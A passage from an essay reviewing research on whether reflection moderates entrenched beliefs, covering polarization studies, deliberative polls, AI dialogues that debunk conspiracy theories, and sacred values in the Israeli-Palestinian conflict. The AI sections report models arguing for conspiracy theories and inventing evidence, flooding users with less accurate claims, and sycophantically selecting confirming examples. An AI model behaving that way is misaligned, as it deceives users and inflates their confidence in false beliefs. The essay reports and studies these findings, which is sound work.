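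Of the participants who saw the pushing version, 24 percent rated it the same as flipping the switch if they saw the switch first, and 45 percent did if they saw the push first. The order swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed the others. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, counting the trapdoor version too, 26 percent rated the two cases the same when the switch came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

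Wording also affected people's choices. Participants chose between saving a fixed number of people from a disaster and taking a gamble that would save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79 percent gambled when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32 percent when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others, but order and wording affected their answers no less. The result surprised the researchers, who still suspected that people with enough expertise would be hard to sway.

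*One Way To Do Philosophy* reports that, in a sample of 4,000 people, those with philosophical training did up to three times better than others on tests of reflection, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. So philosophers are not simply careless. Yet *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings.

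A person who treats pushing and switching alike has dropped a distinction that many people use to resist utilitarianism. The order in which an AI adviser presents such cases could therefore affect whether he becomes a maximizer, though it is less clear that it would affect his principles. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) reported an earlier experiment in which 62 percent of philosophers in one order and 46 percent in the other accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, with no detectable difference between them.

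Ninety-eight seconds is much shorter than a thousand years, and the participants never saw how they would have answered in the other order. With advanced AI, a person could simulate his reflection in both orders and compare the results. If one simulation ended as a utilitarian and the other did not, he would know the order had made the difference, but he would still have to decide which one to believe.

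## Opposed partisans given the same evidence or made to deliberate

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty have rivals to beat, unlike the philosophers who judged trolley cases. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 students from the two camps the same conflicting research on whether executions deter murder. Afterwards, the supporters said they favoured the death penalty more than before, and the opponents said they opposed it more. Psychologists call this belief polarization. If people generally respond to evidence in this way, giving rival zealots all the facts would make them disagree more.

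### The death penalty experiment

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read the result of an invented study, then a fuller account that included criticisms of its methods. They then did the same for a second invented study with the opposite result. At each stage, the students rated how much their views had changed on a scale from −8 to 8. By the end, supporters reported moving an average of 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

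The students also judged the studies by their results. Supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study for how well it was conducted, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. It can be reasonable to be more suspicious of a surprising result, as Lord and colleagues accepted. Most people would look harder for flaws in a study reporting a herbal cure for cancer than in one that found nothing surprising.

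After reading only a study's result, both groups of students reported moving, on average, toward the view it supported. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported moving apart. This is more worrying for anyone who hopes that reflection moderates people, because the details and criticisms gave the students more to think about.

But the students may not have been good judges of how far they had moved. A supporter who feels that a study has attacked his side can report a change of +2 to say that he is still a supporter. Researchers can instead measure change directly, by asking people for their opinion before and after and subtracting. Guess and Coppock report that no replication using this direct measure has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find it on capital punishment when people reported their own change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence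 on Attitudes*, describe polarization as "real but infrequent", which is compatible with the other findings if a few people polarize without shifting the average.

The original experiment also had no control group. Every student read one study on each side, so nobody could separate the effect of the evidence from changes the students would have reported anyway after thinking and writing about the death penalty. Guess and Coppock repeated the design with 118 people online and found the same pattern in self-reported change. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points and opponents 3.1. They concluded that the result is easy to reproduce but does not show that evidence polarizes people.

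### What happens when researchers vary the evidence

To measure the effect of the evidence itself, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people (the corrected count in the article's *Errata*) to read two studies supporting the claim that the death penalty deters crime, two contradicting it, or a mixed or inconclusive pair. People who read two supportive studies ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two contrary ones. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

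Their support for the death penalty changed less. The same comparison gave a difference of 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the effects among opponents were too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense if many opponents think the state shouldn't kill people even if doing so prevents murders. They can accept the new fact and keep their position, like a ruler who would enforce a religious law even if God had never given it.

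The researchers ran two similar experiments on other topics. In one, they surveyed 2,122 Americans shortly after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. About two-thirds saw graphs from an invented study of gun laws, and the rest received no information. Evidence that strict laws don't work reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them, and most of the other effects were close to zero. In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage, which was then $7.25 an hour. The table gives the average minimum wage they wanted afterwards, calculated from the published estimates.

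| | Two videos against a rise | One video on each side | Two videos for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of a rise | $6.28 | $6.89 | $7.32 |
| Supporters of a rise | $10.06 | $11.99 | $13.30 |
| Gap | $3.78 | $5.10 | $5.98 |

Both groups moved towards the position argued in the videos they watched, although the opponents' shift was small enough to be due to chance unless one adjusts for their earlier answers. Supporters who had watched two videos against a rise still wanted $2.74 more than opponents who had watched two in favour.

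Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call it parallel updating when two people move in the same direction in response to the same evidence. They can still disagree afterward because they started far apart. Suppose one person gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being true, another gives it 20 percent, and both see a study that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92 percent, and the second person's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 percent. They are still on opposite sides of the question, but after five such independent studies in total they will be at 99.9 and 98.4 percent.

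Ample time would therefore help much with factual disagreements of this kind. It would help less with disagreements about the minimum wage, because the wage people want also depends on how much they care about low-paid workers compared with, say, employers' freedom to set their own terms.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 of those were statistically significant. In the two experiments with follow-up surveys, the effects weakened but lasted at least ten days.

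### Corrections that backfire

A backfire effect occurs when a correction strengthens the false belief it is meant to remove. A 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous. As Poynter (2016) recounts, they told conservatives that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction and found that the correction made the conservatives more likely to believe that it had.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested for the same backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. Participants read misleading statements by American politicians, and some then read a correction. No correction backfired. An earlier draft covering 36 topics had found a single backfire, also about Iraq's weapons. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals,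 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

So people usually accept facts that are awkward for their side, but they may not act on them. Guess and Coppock cite a trial in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate. People can therefore give up a false reason for a decision and still become more committed to the decision. Researchers later reproduced the trial's result.

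These averages could also hide a small group that moves against the evidence, and for a totalizing movement this is the group that matters. If some people moved towards the evidence while others moved against it, opinions would spread out. Guess and Coppock found no reliable increase in spread for gun control or the death penalty. They found some increase for the minimum wage, but that could also be because some people moved further than others in the same direction. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out a backlash in a few individuals.

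They also looked separately at people with extreme opinions, meaning roughly the top and bottom quarters of their scales. These people's opinions also either moved with the evidence or did not detectably move. In the gun control experiment, how much people cared about the issue made a larger difference. Evidence against strict laws reduced support for them by 18 percentage points among people who considered the issue moderately important, but by only 2 points among those who considered it very important. If this pattern extends to zealots, which is very uncertain, facts will more often leave their views unchanged than make them more extreme.

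### Flawless reasoners who move apart

People might also diverge without making any mistake. Jern and colleagues give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that White is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

The same thing can happen when two people judge whether a preacher is a true prophet. Suppose Nadia and Tom's government arrests a preacher who claims to speak for God. They agree that a corrupt government would have an 80 percent chance of arresting a true prophet, whom it would fear, and a 20 percent chance of arresting a fraud, whom it could bribe. They also agree that an honest government would have the opposite chances, 20 percent for a true prophet and 80 percent for a fraud. They disagree about their own government.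 Nadia is 90 percent sure that it is corrupt, and Tom is 90 percent sure that it is honest. Before the arrest, Nadia thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the preacher is a true prophet, and Tom thinks the chance is 40 percent.

For Nadia, the probability that the government would arrest a true prophet is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the probability that it would arrest a fraud is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

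Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives her new confidence in the preacher as

(0.6 × 0.74) / (0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.26) = 0.81.

Tom's numbers are the reverse, so his confidence falls from 40 to 19 percent. One arrest has widened the gap between them from 20 to 62 percentage points. It has also made each of them slightly more confident in the assumptions about the government that made their views diverge (92 percent instead of 90).

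More information would help here. If Nadia and Tom both learned for certain that the government was honest, the arrest would count against the preacher for both of them, and they would end up at 27 and 14 percent. But the assumption that God lets the faithful suffer to test them is much harder to check than one about a government's honesty. John Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information will agree, but his argument assumes that they start from the same probabilities, which Bayes's rule does not require.

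Jern and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Committed Christians and less religious people read a story in which church leaders covered up new evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The less religious readers became less certain of their beliefs, but the committed ones became more certain. Batson suspected that they were defending themselves against a threat. Jern and colleagues point out that someone who expects the world to keep attacking the true faith could treat the story as further confirmation without being inconsistent.

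Their model can reproduce the original death penalty result too. Suppose a supporter is 80 percent confident that executions deter murder but thinks that most experts disagree and that researchers who are wrong tend to bias their studies. She can then partly dismiss the contrary study as biased. With Jern and colleagues' numbers, reading one study on each side raises her confidence to about 88 percent and lowers that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs from 20 to 12. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned this way.

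Ideal reasoners can also diverge without carefully chosen probabilities. Jern and colleagues picked probabilities at random for situations in which a third factor could affect how people interpreted the evidence, and the ideal reasoners' beliefs diverged in roughly 5 to 12 percent of trials.

Real people seem to diverge less than ideal reasoners would. Jern and colleagues showed 417 people how common each possible invented disease was, then asked them to make a diagnosis from two conflicting tests. When the correct response was to become more certain, and participants had to say which test they trusted more, 43 percent became more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control group. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the task with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025) and found 45 percent compared with 31 percent.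 But average certainty was barely higher than in the control group, although an ideal reasoner's confidence in the likelier type of disease would have risen from 65 to 83 percent.

The researchers' best explanation is that people keep only a couple of possibilities in mind at once. In a second experiment with 1,206 people, the researchers told half the participants that one answer would raise their taxes, and this made no clear difference to how they revised their beliefs. If limited attention keeps ordinary people's views close in such cases, improving their reasoning could move their views further apart.

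This argument has a limit. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on the standard assumptions, a rational person's current opinion must equal her estimate of her future rational opinion. Before the arrest, Nadia thought it was about 55 percent likely. Her confidence would rise to 81 percent if it happened and fall to about 35 percent if it did not. Weighted by their chances, these average 60 percent, which is where she started, so she could not have known in advance that watching the government would strengthen her faith. Had the government left the preacher alone, Tom would have risen to about 65 percent, and the two would have swapped sides.

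By this standard, a zealot who is sure that a thousand years of study would make him more devout is reasoning badly, since he should be that devout already. Dorst himself rejects the usual assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational. Even if he is wrong, ideal reasoners can still end up further apart, though they can't expect reflection to make them more confident of what they already believe.

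### Groups that agree and groups that don't

Nadia and Tom reason alone, but a movement's members would probably reflect together. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested how discussing politics affects people who mostly agree. In 2005, they gathered 63 citizens of Colorado in small groups, most with six members. Some groups came from Boulder, a mainly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mainly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

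Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that after like-minded people talked, even their anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme, and opinions within the groups became more alike. Some people might have exaggerated their views to please the group, much as Wei Dai's account of competition for status would predict, but the change in anonymous statements suggests that at least some had probably changed their minds. This could have happened without any pressure, since someone among allies will mostly hear new arguments for what he already thinks.

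In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers put people with different views in the same small groups, give them briefing materials and have moderators run the discussions. America in One Room was one such event. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues say the hope is that these exercises move people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. The polls are therefore meant to approximate idealized reflection.

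Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in Fishkin's work, support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent over the event. Many had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, but learned in the discussions that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. The figures don't show how long the change lasted, and four in ten still supported forced return. But the result is close to the hopeful case for reflection, in which people want to expel a group because of false beliefs about it and stop wanting to when they learn the truth.

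The two kinds of event differ in who takes part, what participants read and who runs the discussion, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Sunstein (2000) noted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and credited the setting, in which participants receive materials with claims of fact and value on each issue. The mixture of people probably matters too, because someone on the other side can correct a participant who misreads the briefing paper.

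A plan for long reflection would have to make the same choices. If each movement spent a thousand years thinking in its own galaxy, it would be in something like the Colorado experiment. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people as if they "had grown up farther together" would be more like a deliberative poll if it included everyone on Earth, and more like Colorado Springs or Boulder if it included only one side. An AI adviser could reproduce either setting for a single person by giving him everyone's arguments or only his own camp's.

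### Partisans are not zealots

Most participants in these experiments held ordinary opinions about ordinary policies. A theocrat who learns that his scripture is a forgery has much more to lose than a student who decides that executions don't deter murder. The theocrat could lose his friends, his place in the world and his hope of heaven, and he may have killed people for his belief. Of the participants described here, only Batson's Christians held beliefs much like his.

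The experimenters also chose what people read. Outside an experiment, believers can refuse to look at the evidence, and many people avoid political information because they prefer entertainment. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might push people apart in places where opposing sides routinely insult each other or do much worse, but they did not test this. Sunstein (2009) argues that extreme movements and terrorist networks often grow in groups of like-minded people who are cut off from outsiders and have learned to discredit their views. The Colorado groups were a mild version of this, and their members could still argue with outsiders afterwards.

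The outcomes were opinions about policy, not willingness to accept a share. A liberal from Boulder can become more certain about civil unions and still be content for Colorado Springs to govern itself, while someone with milder opinions might insist on one law for both cities.

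## Conversations with AI about entrenched beliefs

In the experiments on the death penalty and gun control, researchers gave people ready-made evidence without asking why they held their opinions. A chatbot can ask people for their reasons and respond to those. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory argue about it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations averaged about eight minutes, and belief in the theories fell by about a fifth.

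Conspiracy theories are a useful test case because many intolerant movements depend on them. Someone who thinks a hidden enemy is plotting to destroy his people has a reason to refuse any division of territory, since he expects the enemy to break any agreement. If he stopped believing in the plot, he might accept a share without changing his values.

### Arguing with believers

The participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI condensed this into a short statement, which the participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the first experiment, a random 60 percent of them then argued with the AI for three rounds. It had their reasons and instructions to change their minds. The other 40 percent discussed a neutral topic with it. Afterwards, everyone rated their statement again.

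Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued about their theory than in the control group. Of those who had argued, 27 percent ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In a second experiment, with slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that belief was recovering. Belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed also fell, by about 3 points.

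The exact figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. According to Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the rules for screening participants differed between the paper and the researchers' code, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected data include 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20 percent. Brendan Nyhan, one of the two researchers who made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

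Many psychologists would have expected facts to do little to change these beliefs. According to one popular theory, people believe in conspiracies because doing so meets a need for control, certainty or a sense of being unique, which is close to Katsafanas's account of fanatics. The chatbot's evidence changed beliefs more than this theory would predict, which suggests that these needs are not the full explanation, though they may be part of it. Among participants who gave their conspiracy theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 11.4.

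### Which part of the conversation matters

The AI in these experiments was knowledgeable, polite, tireless and apparently neutral, and any of these traits might have produced the results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed them one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
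| AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly did worse than the original. In it, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but relied much more on stories and appeals to empathy. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed a difference of several points between the other versions. Even so, facts and arguments seem to account for most of the persuasion.

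Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds slightly more, but people with low trust still moved by about 11 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was a human.

People who say they put their beliefs above the evidence may also be easier to persuade than this suggests. Some of the 2024 participants later answered questions about whether a person's beliefs matter more than the evidence against them. Those who scored low on open-mindedness had still shifted by about 12 points, compared with about 20 for those who scored high. This makes the surveys in which believers say they would side with religion against science look slightly less discouraging, although religious beliefs may not respond in the same way as a conspiracy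 theory about an airport.

The researchers also tested new conspiracy theories, for which an AI has few ready answers. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 believers took part, and the chatbot was again able to counter the theories. Its approach was closer to helping people reflect than to winning an argument, because it asked them to examine their own reasoning and admitted when nobody yet had enough information.

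These results don't show that a longer conversation would eliminate the belief. In a second experiment for *Just the Facts*, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, a full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. Most of the effect therefore came from the first batch of relevant facts, so we can't estimate the effect of a thousand years by multiplying the effect of eight minutes. Average belief after the full dialogue was still 66, and 77 percent of those who started above 50 ended at 50 or above. Someone who is still two-thirds sure that a cabal runs their country may behave much as they did before.

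### The same method in the opposite direction

If facts and good arguments can change people's minds, an AI might also change minds with false claims and bad arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly chose whether the AI argued for or against it. They first used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theories and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for them.

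The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation in which the AI invented evidence.

So two groups of similar people, talking to the same model, ended up about 25 points apart because of a random choice. If both groups had reflected well, that choice should have made much less difference. The fall in belief in the 2024 experiments therefore can't by itself show that participants reflected well, even though they moved towards the truth, because they may have yielded to whoever had more to say.

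The truth did have some advantages. The unrestricted AI moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. The researchers also told the people it had misled that they had been deceived, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction always came last and alongside the admission of deception, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the facts.

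Next, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether for or against conspiracy theories. Its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11. The gap between the two groups was still about 16 points, down from about 25, although only 6 percent of the checkable claims the AI made for the conspiracies were now plainly false. Even an adviser who says only true things can mislead people by leaving out other facts.

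GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. This is encouraging, but the developer decides what a model refuses, and a movement with its own model could decide differently.

### Persuasion by volume

AI can also persuade people better than expert debaters can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate a policy proposal, discuss it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rate it again. The most persuasive humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had voted on which policies to argue for and had researched them for about eight hours. They raised support by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking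 to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

The AI seems to have won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it.

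Someone who gives in because claims arrive faster than he can check them has not reasoned his way to a new view. Some of the claims may also be wrong. In a Bloomberg column on AI propaganda, Parmy Olson describes a study of 19 models and almost 80,000 people in which one model's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when researchers told it to provide a lot of information.

Idealized reflection includes ample time, which should help, because a person could spend a year checking a single conversation instead of having to answer within a minute or two. But an AI could write more in a few seconds than the person could check in that year, so they would still have to rely on that AI, or another one, to choose what was worth checking.

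### Advisers that agree with their users

In practice, a chatbot is more likely to flatter a zealot than to argue with him. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users and praise them sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats it as a bias in the evidence users see. A sycophantic AI picks examples that fit what the user already believes, and even a perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample will become more confident in that belief.

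Suppose a man is 60 percent sure that a rival sect starts 80 percent of the fights in his town. The only alternative he considers, which is true, is that it starts 20 percent. He asks an AI for five examples of recent fights. Each fight the sect started multiplies the odds of his theory by four, and each fight somebody else started divides them by four. In a typical fair sample, the sect would have started one of the five, which would divide his odds by 64 and lower his confidence to about 2 percent. An AI that chooses examples to match his theory gives him four fights that the sect started and one that it did not, which multiplies his odds by 64 and raises his confidence to 99 percent. All five fights really happened, and his only mistake is to treat them as a fair sample.

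In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used GPT in its default form became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third. Those who received random examples of the rule instead encountered numbers that did not fit their guesses. Flattery seems to affect political opinions in a similar way. A 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), states its conclusion in its title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

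A few percentage points of added confidence can be enough to prevent a deal, since the two hostile claimants in the earlier bargaining example each had only 2 points to spare. The 5.4-point increase was measured on number puzzles, but a flattering military adviser on each side could prevent a deal with an increase less than half that size.

According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair it. The AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Willingness to repair a conflict is closer to accepting a share than anything in the conspiracy experiments, because it means living with someone who still disagrees with you. But these were personal conflicts, and someone unwilling to repair one may have no wish to impose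 their values on everyone else.

The participants in that study trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. Costello and Pelrine's participants, who had chosen conspiracy theories they found at least partly credible, also gave higher ratings to the AI that agreed with them. They rated it as more collaborative than the AI that argued against the theory, and they rated its arguments as stronger.

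This creates a selection problem. In the debunking experiments, researchers chose the adviser and paid people to talk to it. Even then, in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5 percent of those in the full dialogue left before giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent in the control group. Outside an experiment, people can leave whenever they like and choose another adviser, and many will prefer one that agrees with them.

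A believer can, in good faith, choose an AI adviser that constrains his reflection. If he is certain that his scripture is true, he will naturally think that an AI that doubts it is mistaken and that one that affirms it is more accurate. The more carefully he chooses by his own standards, the more surely he will end up with constrained reflection. He could avoid this by choosing an adviser before he knew what it would conclude about his religion, but he would have to accept that its conclusion might be unwelcome.

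### An AI that mediates between groups

Rival groups could also share one AI. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Participants write their opinions on a question. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, one AI model then drafts statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each. The participants criticise the result, and the system revises it.

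In a large British study, more than 56 percent of participants preferred an AI system's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Habermolt* (2026). The AI also took account of dissenting opinions and did not simply side with the majority.

A statement that everyone endorses might not settle much. Suppose the Habermas Machine mediated between the believers and the dissenters over the chapel. Both sides could endorse a statement that faith matters to the town and that neighbours should respect each other, and the believers could still want the chapel closed. Searching for the broadest agreement may lead an AI to favour vague statements like this one. The participants' criticisms might make the statement more precise, or they might remove any specifics it had left.

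However, the agreement it seeks doesn't require anyone to change their values, which helps if the aim is to divide resources. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), "common ground" consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A group can likewise accept a border whether or not it believes the border is right. The system could also list the points on which both sides agree they disagree, so that they know what they have to bargain over.

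*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection from the philosopher Volpe, who argues that a search for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not think that deliberation should aim at consensus. This is a fair worry about a democracy that wants its citizens to think for themselves, but it is less serious for two armed groups, who might be glad of any statement they could both sign.

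*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine also doesn't inform participants, and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Yet giving people information seemed to work best on conspiracy theories, and Fishkin's deliberative polls do this with briefing materials. If the believers want the chapel closed because they wrongly think the dissenters are spies, a mediator that never corrects them will look for a compromise between the truth and a false accusation.

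*Habermolt* explores a further step, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people a lot of reading. But a zealot whose representative made concessions would not have heard the arguments for them, and would probably think it had betrayed him.

### From beliefs to tolerance

Most of these experiments measured whether people believed a claim or supported a policy. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues came closer to measuring hostility in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study of 1,224 people who believed such theories. Belief in the theories fell after the conversations, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably.

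This supports the hope that some hatred depends on false beliefs and weakens when those beliefs weaken. The example of the man who wanted to expel a minority for poisoning wells has a historical basis, since medieval Christians accused Jews of exactly that. But a warmer opinion of Jews does not imply a willingness to leave them undisturbed. A missionary may be very fond of the people whose religion he hopes to abolish, and people often tolerate neighbours they dislike.

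In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Giving away money is a stronger sign of commitment than moving a slider. But most of the donors presumably already thought that helping children was good, so the AI probably got them to act on a value they had rather than giving them a new one.

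Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI changed people's moral stance. In such persuasion experiments, the researchers normally choose the conclusion and the AI argues for it. The experiments can therefore show that people's moral opinions can change, but not what people would conclude if left to reflect.

No published experiment appears to have studied people with extremist or absolute religious commitments using AI to examine their own values over a long period, or tested whether AI-assisted reflection makes such people more willing to accept a share. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary people who spent a few minutes discussing their conspiracy theories about assassinations with an AI.

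In a simple, direct test, researchers could ask committed believers, before and after some months of conversation, whether they would accept a permanent division that left their rivals free to live as they liked. Researchers could give different participants the same arguments in different orders, or advisers with different starting assumptions, and see whether the participants reached the same conclusions. They would need to ask separately about participants' factual beliefs, their values and their willingness to accept the division.

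Recruitment would be harder. Someone who thinks their scripture has already answered every important question has little reason to spend months discussing it with an AI, and many of the believers who did volunteer would probably already have doubts.

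## Offers to trade sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Researchers have asked committed people in the West Bank and Gaza about a permanent division, but did not give them months to reflect first. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports how Israeli settlers and Palestinians responded to hypothetical peace deals. Some participants regarded what they would have to give up as sacred, meaning that no benefit to their people could justify the loss. Adding money to the deal made these people angrier and more supportive of violence. They became less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred, even though they gained nothing material from it.

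### Three versions of each deal

The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in August 2005, a few days before Israel withdrew from Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees that December, and 719 Palestinian students in May and June 2006. Half of the students identified with the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise, but not all ruled it out completely. Forty-six percent of the settlers said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. More than 80 percent of the refugees took the same position on the right of return, their claim to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel. Fifty-four percent of the students held both this right and Jerusalem sacred.

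Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random, of a deal that would have created two states. The first version contained only a painful concession, and the other two added something to it. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one per group.

| Group | Concession | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
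| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic additions were meant to have no practical value. For example, under the settlers' deal, Israel would already take in no refugees, so it would gain nothing material if Palestinians also renounced the right of return.

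The material addition reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred, but increased both among those who did. Refugees who held the right of return sacred also reacted badly to the addition. It was money in some deals, but in one settler deal and one refugee deal it was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the other side's violence.

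The symbolic addition had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. It roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust. For example, if 40 percent did so after reading the plain deal, about 26 percent would after reading the symbolic one. It also cut the odds that a settler would intensely support violence by about three quarters, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack by about half.

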